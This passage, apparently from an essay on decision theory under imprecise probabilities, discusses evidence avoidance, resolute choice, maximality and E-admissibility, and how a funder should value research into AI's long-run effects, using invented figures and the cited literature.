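Whether a rational person would be resolute is still in dispute, and Ye takes no side. The main objection, raised by Patrick Maher and Steele, is that resolute people sometimes have to act against their own preferences. A resolute funder that learned X from the report would have to fund the programme, even though its rule now ranks holding back higher. A sophisticated person treats a plan they won't want to carry out as unavailable, and chooses among the others.

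David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen defend resoluteness, partly because sophisticated people can end up with an outcome that is certain to be worse. Suppose the funder pays 15 to avoid the report and then funds the programme. It ends up with 85 if the programme helps and −115 if it backfires. If it had read the report for free and funded the programme anyway, it would have ended up with 100 or −100. It is 15 worse off in both cases because it paid to protect itself from its own later decision.

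That gives the funder a strong reason, before it reads the report, to want to be resolute. The reason is weaker afterwards, because the good result that would have offset the −40 depended on a finding that didn't occur. Lara Buchak connects the dispute to a deeper one about whether an agent is a single person who persists over time or a series of momentary selves with separate interests. An organisation may be made up of different people when it commissions a report and when it reads it, which makes resolve harder to rely on. But it can also use contracts and written procedures, so it depends less on resolve than an individual does.

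### What giving up independence costs

The problem comes from violating the independence axiom of standard decision theory, so it can also arise outside the marble example and with different numbers for the funder. The axiom requires that your choice between two options stay the same when each is mixed with a third option in the same proportions.

The worst-case funder violates independence. The plan to fund after either finding and the plan to fund only after not-X differ only in what happens after X, so independence requires the funder to rank them the same way as it would rank funding and holding back after learning X. But beforehand the funder prefers the plan to fund after either finding, which guarantees 20 rather than −20, and after learning X it prefers to hold back, which guarantees 0 rather than −40.

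Peter Wakker showed in 1988 how a reversal like this leads to avoiding information. Ye sets out the argument, which goes as follows:

1. Before the evidence, a person prefers the plan "A if E is true, otherwise C" to the plan "B if E is true, otherwise C".

2. If they learned that E is true, they would prefer B to A.

3. If they find out whether E is true before choosing, they will therefore end up carrying out the second plan. If they choose now, they can have the first.

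4. They prefer the first plan, so they prefer not to find out, and would pay at least a small amount to avoid it.

The argument also applies to people whose probabilities are precise. Ye's example uses Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice, in which a person can give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Three states have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and another pays −1, 4 and 0. If the person squares the chance of each improvement, the first lottery scores about 0.28 and the second about 0.14, so they pick the first. If they learn that the third state is ruled out, the scores become about 1.11 and 1.22, and they switch to the second. They would rather not know whether the third state is ruled out, because if it is, they would choose the second lottery, which they now consider worse.

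Bradley and Steele argue that a theory of choice for imprecise beliefs must violate either independence or ordering, the axiom that any two options can be ranked. The worst-case rule satisfies ordering but violates independence. They would rather give up ordering, which leads them to maximality, a rule that sometimes permits people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to.

This is a serious objection to using the worst-case rule one decision at a time. It is much weaker against planning in advance, because step 3 assumes that the person will follow their new preferences once the evidence arrives. Ye notes that the existing arguments for evidence avoidance in theories without independence all assume sophisticated choice. So the funder can keep the worst-case rule without avoiding evidence, but only if it can commit to a plan in advance.

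### Trusting one's informed self

The problem can also be framed as whether the funder trusts the opinions it will have after reading the report. The philosopher Nilanjan Das blames what he calls unreflective inquiry, in which a person updates by a rule that breaks a weak reflection principle. A reflection principle is a requirement that links one's present opinions to one's later ones. In an unreflective inquiry, norms that govern choices at a single moment can make it irrational to gather free evidence. Das instead proposes a norm that covers choices over time, under which free evidence keeps its value. Like resolute choice, his remedy denies that each decision should be judged in isolation.

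In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) uses a puzzle by Roger White to illustrate the conflict between dilation and the simplest kind of reflection. Jack has a fair coin, and he knows whether some claim A is true, while you know nothing about it. He paints over both sides so you can't tell which is heads, then writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "A" showing, which means it landed heads exactly if A is true. Your credence in heads therefore dilates from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if it lands with "not A" showing.

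If you must always adopt the range of probabilities you know you will have later, then before the toss you would have to be completely unsure whether a coin you know to be fair will land heads. White concludes that something is wrong with imprecise credences. Molinari instead rejects this requirement, which is a version of the reflection principle, and proposes a weaker test of trust. By this test, you defer to an expert if, supposing the expert thinks a gamble has positive expected value under every probability in their set, you think so too.

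People with imprecise credences always defer to their informed selves in this sense, provided that every possibility has a positive probability and exactly one of the possible findings will occur. Suppose that after each of certain findings, a gamble has positive expected value under every probability function in the set. Given that one of those findings occurs, the gamble's expected value under each function is a weighted average of its expected values after each finding. Those values are all positive, so the average is positive too.

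Molinari restates the result for a choice between two options, in terms of a box. The box contains whichever option you would definitely prefer if you were informed, or your default option if you would still have no definite preference. You should prefer the box to the default as long as there is some chance that it contains the other option.

The funder with the sharing report has this trust only trivially, because neither finding makes funding better than holding back at every value of a, or worse at every value. If the default is to fund, the box always contains funding, so it is worth exactly as much as funding without the report. The funder can pass Molinari's test and still pay up to 20 to avoid the report, because its worst-case rule will make it hold back after a finding that gives no definite preference. Molinari accepts that deferring to one's informed self is a weaker way of valuing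 evidence than never being willing to pay to avoid it. The box is still useful because a funder could adopt it as a policy.

### How an organisation could bind itself

Bradley and Steele compare backward induction to the story of Odysseus and the sirens, whose song makes sailors wreck their ships. Odysseus knows that he would jump overboard if he heard it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The crew stop their own ears with wax. Paying to avoid a report is like using the wax, since it prevents a bad decision by keeping the information out. A funder that can commit to a plan in advance, as Odysseus does, can read the report and still avoid the bad decision.

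The simplest way for the funder to commit is to sign the grant agreement before opening the report. This works for the sharing report, where the best plan is to fund the grant regardless of what the report finds, and the funder can still use the report for other decisions. It would work poorly for the 80% study, which is valuable only because the funder can respond to it.

Before commissioning a study of that kind, the board could write down what it will do after each possible finding. It could then ask a grants officer to carry out the instructions without another vote. Ye mentions such devices, which stop a person from deliberating again after the evidence arrives.

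When the findings are too varied to list, the board could turn Molinari's box into a standing rule and do what it would have done without the report, unless the finding makes another option better under every probability in the set. Under this rule, free evidence can't lower the decision's expected value under any of these probabilities, because the board changes course only when doing so raises expected value under all of them. With p from 0.4 to 0.7, the funder would hold back without research, but the rule lets it fund after a favourable result from the 80% study, so it gets the full 20 that the study is worth to a worst-case planner.

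The rule can also waste good evidence. Suppose that p lies between 0.55 and 0.85. Without research, the worst-case funder funds the programme, which guarantees 10. An unfavourable result from the 80% study lowers the range to between about 0.23 and 0.59. Funding is then better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others, so the standing rule keeps the funding in place and the guarantee at 10. A plan to follow the study's result would have guaranteed 35. A written plan is therefore better when the board can list the possible findings.

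A funder that decides in batches needs no commitment device. Suppose it has 100 programmes like this one, each with its own sharing report, and sharing affects all of them in the same way. If the result is X in 50 reports and not-X in the other 50, funding all 100 programmes is worth 2,000 for every value of a, because gains in one half offset losses in the other. A worst-case funder that considers the programmes one at a time would fund none of them and get 0. Johanna Thoma has defended resolute choice on similar grounds, arguing that it lets risk-averse people align their single choices with their long-run preferences. But the gain from batching disappears if sharing could affect each programme differently, because the worst case would then be −40 for every programme, with no gains to offset the losses.

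A plan also needs to allow for surprises. The report might reveal that the grantee misrepresented its earlier work, which nobody listed as a possible finding. The board should be able to reconsider then, but not merely because its range has widened as expected. One safeguard is to require anyone who wants to reopen the decision to name a fact that the plan didn't cover. This won't always work, since people who have become nervous about a grant can usually find one. A funder that doubts its own discipline has more reason to sign early, or even to leave a dilating report unread.

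### Do people avoid ambiguous evidence?

These arguments concern what a decision-maker should do, but they also imply a prediction about ambiguity-averse people. Shishkin and Ortoleva tested this prediction in the laboratory (*Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, 2019; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023).

Subjects could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, winning $20 if they were right and nothing otherwise. In the main test, they knew that the urn held 50 balls of each colour. A computer drew the ball and also drew a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. The computer then reported the ball's actual colour if the chip was one colour, and the wrong colour if the chip was the other.

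The message should cause dilation. If the chance of a true message could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, someone who started at 0.5 moves to a range from 0.2 to 0.8 after either message. For a risk-neutral subject who values the bet by its worst case, its value would drop from $10 to $4. Another common way of updating is to keep only the probabilities that made the message most likely. Subjects who do this should react the same way, because every probability in the set gives each message a 0.5 chance, so they discard none.

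Each subject answered six questions, three about the urn with known contents and three about an urn with unknown contents. For each urn, they valued the bet first without a message and then with one, by choosing between the bet and a series of sure amounts from $0 to $20. The third question measured how much they wanted the message by asking them to choose between betting without it and betting with it for a prize up to $5 larger or smaller. The experimenters varied which urn came first and paid each subject for one randomly selected question, on top of $25 in fixed fees. They classified subjects as ambiguity averse if they valued the bet on the known urn more than the bet on the unknown one.

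The predicted effect should have been easy to see. A worst-case subject whose range becomes 0.4 to 0.6 would need the whole extra $5 to accept the message, since 0.4 × $25 is $10, which is what the bet is worth without the message. A subject whose range becomes 0.2 to 0.8 would refuse the message even with the extra $5.

Most subjects were ambiguity averse or neutral, and a majority of these did not change their valuation of the bet. Subjects who were more ambiguity averse were not reliably more likely to change their valuation, and their changes weren't reliably larger. These subjects also typically valued the message at zero. Subjects who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially, as dilation predicts for people who focus on the best case, although many of them also valued the message at close to zero.

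For the urn with unknown contents, ambiguity-averse subjects raised their valuations slightly after a message, and ambiguity-seeking subjects lowered theirs. Standard theory doesn't predict a direction here, because a message can also shrink a range. Suppose you think red has a probability of 0.3 if messages are 70% reliable, and 0.7 if they are 30% reliable. After the message "red", both possibilities give red a probability of 0.5.

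Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest several explanations for the lack of reaction to the known urn. People may form the best plan in advance and carry it out, as in a theory of updating by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff. They may use a different updating rule, such as one by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that rules out cases in which all news is bad news. Or they may choose to ignore a message that would make them dilate if they took it in. Any of these could produce a change of zero, so the result doesn't show that people are resolute. Some subjects may also have assumed that the message was as likely to be false as true.

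The result also doesn't show that ambiguous messages have no effect in general. In an experiment in Epstein and Halevy's *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (2023), people departed further from Bayes' rule when they didn't know how accurate a signal was. Yucheng Liang found that people underreacted to uncertain information, especially when it was good news. Neither study tested dilation.

The laboratory evidence therefore counts against the prediction that ambiguity-averse people will pay to avoid a report like the one on sharing, at least for bets of $20 on urns. It is less informative about a board whose procedures require the worst-case rule. Such a board would have to hold back after either finding, even if each member would have ignored the report when deciding alone.

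## What guidance do maximality and E-admissibility give?

The worst-case rule ranks any two options, even when which one is better depends on which probabilities in the credal set are used. It therefore requires the funder to hold back after reading the report on sharing, although funding is better under some probabilities in the funder's set. Maximality and E-admissibility don't rank the options in such cases. They sort options into permitted and forbidden, and require an option only when it is the only one permitted.

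### Three ways to rule options out

Maximality forbids an option if a single other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the credal set. E-admissibility allows an option only if it is best, or tied for best, at some probability in the set. E-admissibility is usually credited to Levi, and *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) describes it as often favoured. Interval dominance is weaker than both rules because it forbids an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.

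Troffaes compares the rules with a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. There are six bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value over the range | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three rules |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three rules |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, interval dominance |
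| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 6 is worse than bet 1 at every probability in the range. Interval dominance still permits bet 6, because it compares the best case for one bet with the worst case for another, and these can occur at different probabilities. Bet 5 is not the best bet at any probability in the range, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits bet 5 because no single bet is better at every probability. Bet 3 is worse than bet 5 if the probability of heads is below 0.35, and bet 2 is worse than bet 5 if it is above about 0.41. The worst-case rule also selects bet 5, so someone who follows that rule can choose a bet that no member of the credal committee would pick.

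Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because nothing can beat an option at a probability where it is best. Every option that interval dominance forbids is also forbidden by maximality, because if one option's lowest value is above another's highest, it is better at every probability. Troffaes therefore suggests applying interval dominance first to reduce the number of options that must be tested for maximality. With 20 proposals, interval dominance requires calculating 20 lowest and 20 highest values, while maximality requires up to 380 pairwise calculations.

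### What may the funder pay for perfect information?

Suppose again that p lies between 0.4 and 0.7 and that perfect information about the programme costs c. The funder can buy the information, fund the programme without it, or hold back. These options are worth 100p − c, 200p − 100 and 0. The following thresholds come from arithmetic on the invented figures:

1. Buying beats funding when c is below 100(1 − p). This is at least 30 across the range, so buying beats funding everywhere if c is below 30.

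2. Buying beats holding back when c is below 100p. This is at least 40, so buying beats holding back everywhere if c is below 40.

3. Buying is best at some probability if c is no more than the highest standard value of the information, which is 50, at p = 0.5.

4. Funding beats buying everywhere only if c is above 60, because at p = 0.4 the information saves the funder 60 compared with funding blindly. Holding back beats buying everywhere only if c is above 70.

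| Cost of perfect information | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Buying | Buying |
| From 30 to just under 40 | Buying, funding | Buying, funding |
| From 40 to 50 | Buying, funding, holding back | Buying, funding, holding back |
| Above 50, up to 60 | Buying, funding, holding back | Funding, holding back |
| Above 60 | Funding, holding back | Funding, holding back |

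Both rules therefore require the funder to buy the research at any price below 30. Between 30 and 40, the funder may skip the research only if it then funds the programme. Doing neither would be a mistake, because buying the research has a higher expected value at every p.

Interval dominance permits buying at any price up to 70 and doesn't require it even at a price of 1. At that price, buying is worth between 39 and 69, and funding is worth between −20 and 40. These ranges overlap, so the rule permits funding without the information. But at the probability that makes funding worth 40, buying is worth 69. Interval dominance is of little use for valuing research because it doesn't compare options at the same probability.

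### A purchase that is best nowhere

The two stricter rules disagree about prices between 50 and 60. At a price of 55, the expected values are:

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for 55 | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Fund | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin between funding and holding back | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At every p, the funder has a better option than buying, which is to hold back at low values of p and to fund at high ones. But the funder doesn't know which p to use, and no single option is better than buying across the whole range. Funding is worse than buying when p is below 0.45, and holding back is worse when p is above 0.55. Maximality therefore permits buying.

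The coin toss beats buying by exactly 5 at every probability in the range. So if the funder can randomise, maximality rules out buying, and its ceiling falls to the ceiling under E-admissibility. A grant of half the size would have the same result without randomising, provided that half the money has half the effect. Troffaes shows that the two rules always agree once the menu contains every mixture of its options. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option at every probability in the range, because at some probability that option is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and therefore at least as good as any mixture of them.

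In a footnote, Bradley and Steele say that the rules ordinarily coincide when the sets of probabilities and utilities are closed and convex. A closed and convex set of probabilities isn't enough by itself. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 includes its ends and all mixtures of its members, but the rules still differ at a price of 55. The menu also has to include mixtures of the options.

In an example like this one, maximality and E-admissibility agree when only two options are available. Both permit buying for 55 when the only alternative is funding, or when it is holding back. E-admissibility forbids buying only when all three options are available. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that E-admissibility, unlike the other rules it reviews up to that point, selects a set of options directly, without first defining a preference between pairs. An analyst who compares proposals two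 at a time therefore can't apply it.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on choice for both maximality and E-admissibility, so anyone who rejects one of the rules must reject at least one of its conditions. The case against a price of 55 seems strong if the funder can make a half-sized grant, but it is less clear if the only alternative is a coin toss. In the competition results published by Aldred and Tremlett, one judge doubts that people with imprecise beliefs must prefer to randomise. The judge also doubts that we can tell which actions are best under some probability in the credal set and which are best under none. This is easy when p is the only unknown, but a funder with hundreds of uncertain inputs may have no idea whether some combination of them makes a study the best buy.

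### The thresholds in general

The same reasoning gives thresholds for any finite menu and any closed credal set. Let R(a, P) be the expected regret of option a under P, measured against the best outcome in each state:

Both rules require buying below: min over P of minₐ R(a, P)

E-admissibility permits buying up to: max over P of minₐ R(a, P)

Maximality permits buying up to: minₐ of max over P of R(a, P)

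The first two are the lowest and highest values in the range, because minₐ R(a, P) is the standard value of perfect information for each probability function P, as in the proof about the lowest value. The third is the smallest maximum regret the funder can secure by sticking to one uninformed option. It can't be lower than the second, because using one option for every probability function can't give less regret than choosing the best option for each.

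Iskandar says rules that return sets of options need a further convention for selecting or reporting before they give information a single value, but doesn't develop one. So the three thresholds are not Iskandar's results, though they use Iskandar's way of writing the value of perfect information. They don't supply the convention either, since they give a required price and a maximum price with a gap between them instead of a single value.

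| Range for p | Buying required below | E-admissible up to | Maximal up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.71 | 29 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The two ceilings are the same when one option is best across the whole set of probabilities, as funding is in the top row. Otherwise, the gap between them grows as the range widens. Under complete ignorance, maximality, unlike E-admissibility, permits the funder to pay 100 for information that is worth no more than 50 at any probability. Neither rule requires the funder to pay anything in this case.

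### Studies that leave the next choice open

Unlike perfect information, a study may not settle what to do next. The 80% study does settle it when p ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. The range becomes about 0.73 to 0.90 after good news and about 0.14 to 0.37 after bad news, so both rules require funding in the first case and holding back in the second. The funder can foresee this, so the study has one expected value at each p, which is 20 less than that of perfect information. All three thresholds therefore drop by 20. The funder must buy the study if it costs less than 10, and may pay up to 30 under E-admissibility or 40 under maximality.

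After the 60% study, the range is about 0.50 to 0.78 if the finding is favourable and about 0.31 to 0.61 if it is unfavourable. With a favourable finding, funding is better than holding back except at the very bottom of the range, where the two tie, so we assume that the funder goes ahead. With an unfavourable finding, funding could be worth anything from about −38 to 22, so both rules permit either choice.

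This makes it hard to value the study beforehand. At p = 0.7, following the study is worth 30 and funding whatever it finds is worth 40, and the funder can't predict which of these it will do. Bradley and Steele's solution is to keep both numbers. In their version of backward induction, each probability function assigns a set of expected values to an option, with one value for every combination of later choices that the rule would permit:

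| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, then hold back after bad news | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Study, then fund after bad news too | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Fund without the study | −20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Hold back without the study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They then adjust maximality so that one option rules out another only if, at every p, the first's lowest value is above the second's highest. This applies the interval dominance test separately at each probability, which avoids the mistake of comparing a value at p = 0.4 with a value at p = 0.7.

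By this test, the funder may pay up to 20 for the 60% study, because at p = 0.4 the study could leave the funder 20 better off than funding without it. A similar extension of E-admissibility permits the purchase at any price below 10. Neither rule requires the funder to accept the study, even if it is free. At p = 0.7, the funder might read the study, hold back after bad news and get 30, instead of the 40 it could have got by funding at once.

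If several findings leave the choice open, the report has a possible value for each combination of later choices. Consider the report on whether developers will share the programme's results, and the committee member who thinks the programme has a 0.9 probability of helping after finding X and 0.3 after not-X. For this member, funding is worth 80 after X and −40 after not-X, and holding back is worth 0. Each finding has probability 0.5, so the report is worth 40 if the committee funds only after X, 20 if it funds after either finding, 0 if it holds back after both, and −20 if it funds only after not-X. Leaving the report unread is worth 20. Neither option rules out the other, so maximality permits the funder to read the report. The worst-case rule, reapplied after the finding, did not permit this.

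### Free evidence is always permitted

Bradley and Steele prove that this holds for all free evidence. Under their version of maximality, someone who can either learn first or choose now is always permitted to learn first. The proof uses Good's theorem for one member of the committee at a time:

1. Take any probability function P in the credal set. If its holder could make all the choices alone, Good's theorem says that learning and then picking the best option after each finding would be worth at least as much as choosing now.

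2. After each finding, the option that this member thinks best is among those the committee permits. No other option can beat it at every probability, because none beats it under this member's own updated probabilities.

3. The value in step 1 is therefore one of the values that P assigns to learning. The highest of those values is at least as high as the best that P expects from choosing now. The committee may permit other options too, but they can only add values to the set.

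4. To rule out learning, choosing now would have to be better at every P even when its lowest value is set against the highest value of learning. By step 3, it isn't better in this sense at any P.

The proof also works for E-admissibility, since an option that one member thinks best is E-admissible by definition. Step 2 fails under the worst-case rule, because after the finding a pessimistic member can make the committee forbid the option that another member thinks best.

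The theorem doesn't require people to accept free evidence or forbid them from paying to avoid it. In the urn example, Bradley and Steele's rule permits any payment below 1.5 to stay ignorant, although the bet is worth only 1. Similarly, suppose the sharing report will be published tomorrow and the funder can avoid seeing it only by paying for a rushed signing today. Maximality permits the funder to pay up to 40 for this, although the programme is worth only 20. At a price of 30, the rushed grant is worth −10, but the member described above fears that the committee would fund only after not-X, which that member values at −20.

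Payments like this make sense only if the funder has no free way to leave the evidence unread. If the funder can sign today at no extra cost, signing today is better than paying, whatever the probability.

Bradley and Steele say that the problem cases apparently all involve dilation, in which every finding widens the range. But the 60% study can produce a problem case without dilation, since a favourable finding narrows the width of the funder's range from 0.30 to about 0.28. Suppose that the study is free and that avoiding it costs 5. At p = 0.7, paying to avoid the study and then funding is worth 35, while reading it and holding back after bad news is worth 30. Maximality therefore permits the payment. The problem arises because the choice after bad news is unsettled. Dilation can leave that choice unsettled, but so can a range that was wide to begin with.

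### The trilemma

Bradley and Steele present their result as a way out of three claims that can't all be true:

- It is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.
- A rational person may have imprecise beliefs.
- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence.

They regard giving up imprecise beliefs as a last resort. They also consider defining evidence as free for a given theory only if, under that theory, people should never pay to avoid it. This definition would make the third claim false and the first one empty. They reject it because Good's definition of free evidence seems intuitive to them and applies to many decision theories. Instead, they weaken the first claim so that a rational person is never required to avoid free evidence but may sometimes be permitted to.

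They stop there because they think no rule does better. Rules that rank every pair of options have to give up independence, and can then require people to pay for ignorance. They cite a 1993 theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton to the same effect. Maximality and E-admissibility leave some pairs unranked, and at worst permit people to pay for ignorance without requiring it.

This argument is less complete than the proof before it. It covers rules that rank every pair of options and rules about as permissive as E-admissibility, but it doesn't exclude a rule that leaves some pairs unranked and requires people to accept free evidence whenever accepting it is permissible. That requirement would look ad hoc, though perhaps no more so than permission to spend 30 to protect a grant worth 20. The argument also assumes that the funder uses backward induction, and a funder that plans in advance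 has no reason to pay.

### Do these rules permit too much?

The theorem that maximality permits learning holds partly because maximality forbids so little. Mogensen calls maximality a permissive principle and finds it plausible under deep uncertainty. He concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that is compatible with a focus on the long-term future and doesn't downplay how uncertain that future is.

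Both rules can permit choices that look wrong together. Suppose the funder considers two separate programmes that have the same unknown p between 0.4 and 0.7. On Monday, it buys perfect information about the first for 45. On Tuesday, it declines to buy perfect information about the second for 35 and funds that programme blindly. Both rules permit each decision. But if the funder had funded the first programme blindly and bought the information about the second, it would have been 10 better off in expectation at every p.

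This resembles Elga's pair of bets and can be answered the same way. If the funder treats the two days as one decision, maximality forbids the expensive combination. On Tuesday, however, the funder has already spent Monday's 45, and maximality applied only to Tuesday's options does not require consistency with Monday's choice. For that, the funder would need a further policy for choosing among permitted budgets.

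The rules are also sensitive to outliers and small updates. According to Aldred and Tremlett's results, a judge singled out this objection in an entry to the 2026 competition. Suppose p lies between 0.499 and 0.9. Funding is then worth between −0.2 and 80, and both rules permit the funder to hold back. If minor news raises the lower end to 0.501, both rules require it to fund. Equally minor news can change the choice of a funder with a precise probability, but only when the two options are worth nearly the same to it. Here the funder could be giving up almost 80 just before the change. The verdict also depends on the end of the range, which is usually its vaguest part.

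Defenders can reply that the rule permits holding back without recommending it. The permission means that the evidence doesn't settle the comparison, so the funder may decide on other grounds. Bradley and Steele see it as an advantage of maximality that it doesn't impose a preference where the committee has none. Both rules also become more informative as beliefs become more precise. Troffaes notes that shrinking the credal set never makes a new option permissible, which isn't true of the worst-case rule.

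That defence works better for some questions than for others. At a price of 20, buying perfect information is required for every p from 0.4 to 0.7, so the rules give clear guidance on cheap, accurate research. They give much less guidance on expensive or inaccurate research, and most studies of AI's long-run effects are likely to be inaccurate.

### Can preferences come in degrees?

One response is to grade comparisons. On this approach, one option can be better than another to some degree even if the credal set isn't unanimous. The competition entry explored criteria that compare the midpoints of options' ranges of expected value. A simple index for comparing an option with doing nothing takes the share of its range above zero and subtracts the share below zero. If the range runs from L to H, with L negative and H positive, the index is:

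(H + L) / (H − L)

For p from 0.4 to 0.7, funding is worth between −20 and 40, so the degree to which it is better than holding back is 20/60, or about 0.33. For p from 0.499 to 0.9, the degree is about 0.995, and it reaches 1 when the lower end passes 0.5. Using degrees removes the jump from no verdict to a firm requirement, and moving a vague end of the range slightly usually changes the degree only slightly.

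To compare two risky options, we can divide the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their ranges' half-widths. Buying perfect information at price c has a range from 40 − c to 70 − c, so its midpoint is 55 − c and its half-width is 15. Funding has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 30. The degree to which buying is better than funding is (55 − c − 10) / (15 + 30), or (45 − c) / 45. This is about 0.22 at a price of 35 and zero at a price of 45.

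The funder would pay the same price of 45 if it gave equal weight to the best and worst cases, which is equivalent to setting p to 0.55. In this example, grading by midpoints therefore leads to the same choice as a precise credence of 0.55, even though the funder used a range because its evidence didn't favour any one number.

Grading an option by the share of the credal set on which it is better has the same problem. At a price of 45, buying is better than funding for every p below 0.55, which is half of the range from 0.4 to 0.7. But the funder could describe the same credal set by the odds that the programme helps, p / (1 − p). The range is then 2/3 to 7/3, and buying is better for odds below 11/9, which is only a third of it. As with van Fraassen's cubes, the share depends on the scale, and choosing a scale acts as a weighting.

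Defenders of maximality can argue further that if each probability function in the set is just one acceptable way of completing beliefs that the evidence leaves incomplete, then none of them is an outlier in any sense that matters, and counting them is uninformative. Supporters of grading can answer that people rarely consider all the probabilities inside a credal set equally plausible and all those outside it worthless. If plausibility declines gradually, some probabilities near the end of a range should have less influence than those well inside it. The midpoint index doesn't reflect this, because it uses only the ends of the range, which should have the least influence.

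Ranking options by the midpoints of their ranges can also make the ranking depend on an irrelevant earlier grant. Suppose three advisers value option A at 10, 0 and 0, and all three value option B at 4. The midpoints are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher. Now suppose the funder has already made another grant, which the advisers value at 0, −20 and 20. With this grant included, A is worth 10, −20 and 20, and B is worth 4, −16 and 24. The midpoints become 0 and 4, so B ranks higher, although the grant adds the same amount to both options in each adviser's view. This violates the independence axiom, which the worst-case rule also violates. Maximality permits both options with or without the grant, because it depends only on the difference between A and B in each adviser's view.

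A better version of grading would start from reasons to think some probabilities in the range are more plausible than others. Lewis thinks people nearly always have such reasons, and a funder that has them should use them. But if the reasons are good enough to supply numerical weights, the funder can average over the range and use the standard formulas. If they only show that values near 0.4 are somewhat less plausible than values near 0.6, they might justify a narrower range, under which maximality and E-admissibility would give more guidance. With p from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, both rules require the funder to buy perfect information at any price below 40, rather than only below 30, and forbid buying it above 50.

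## Is research justified when its own side effects are indeterminate?

With p from 0.4 to 0.7, maximality and E-admissibility both require the funder to buy perfect information at any price below 30. That threshold assumes, as Good's theorem does, that research changes nothing except what the funder knows. But research on AI futures also takes people and money away from other work and draws attention to its subject, and someone may use its findings to build dangerous systems faster. If nobody can tell whether these effects do more good than harm, the funder may be as undecided about the research as it was about the programme.

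### Side effects in the running example

Suppose that perfect information costs 5 and that its side effects could be worth anything from −s to +s, compared with not doing the research. The credal set contains every combination of a side effect in this range and a value of p from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures are again invented.

At worst, the side effects add s to the cost. Buying beats funding the programme blindly at every probability only if 5 + s is below 30, and it beats holding back only if 5 + s is below 40. Maximality and E-admissibility agree here:

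| Size of the side effects | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| s below 25 | Buying |
| s from 25 to just under 35 | Buying, funding |
| s of 35 or more | Buying, funding, holding back |

No value of s rules out buying, because the side effects could be as good as +s. Once s is large, though, improving the research hardly helps the funder choose. If s is 1,000, all three options would still be permitted even if the information were free or the programme's stakes doubled. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, meaning that a small improvement to one of two incomparable options doesn't make it the better one.

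When research is less accurate, it takes less harm from side effects to make buying it optional. The rules require the funder to buy the 80% study only if it costs less than 10, so at a price of 5, the harm from its side effects must stay below 5. Only the bad end of the range affects this requirement, so a funder needs to show that the side effects can't be very bad, but not that they are good. For example, buying perfect information is still required if its side effects could be anywhere from −10 to +500, but a range from −30 to +500 makes it optional.

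A worst-case funder can guarantee 35 − s by buying the research and 0 by holding back, so it refuses once s exceeds 35. It refuses only because it treats holding back as having no side effects. Suppose instead that the long-run side effects of each option range independently from −50 to +50. Buying then guarantees −15 and holding back guarantees −50, so the worst-case funder buys. Maximality permits either option, because the difference between their side effects ranges from −100 to +100.

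### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni thinks that for anyone who cares about all consequences, however distant, the side effects are always too unclear for such a comparison. His argument in *Cluelessness* has three premises, which apply to research as follows:

1. To prefer doing the research on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that learning is usually a sensible thing to do.

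2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank research above not doing it, below it or level with it. We shouldn't make up a precise value or force ourselves to make a best guess.

3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse. There are possibilities nobody has thought of, and we conceive of others only as broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover futures of very different value.

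He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action, including research, to any other on impartial grounds. The first premise doesn't require knowing what the idealised self would think, because "expect" covers rough and informal weighing. The second rests on the general case for imprecise credences. Most of the dispute about research concerns the third.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. On one set of guesses, the work lowers the probability of a future run by rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point, of one run by malevolent humans by 0.1 and of everything else by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the work has a value of −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0058. But if the benevolent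 future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses, and thinks choosing between them would be arbitrary.

Under his ranges, the work could lower the probability of a future run by rogue AI by as much as 2 percentage points, but it could also raise it by as much as 1. It could backfire by speeding up AI capabilities, making companies complacent, or attracting people who would have reduced the risk more effectively by doing something else.

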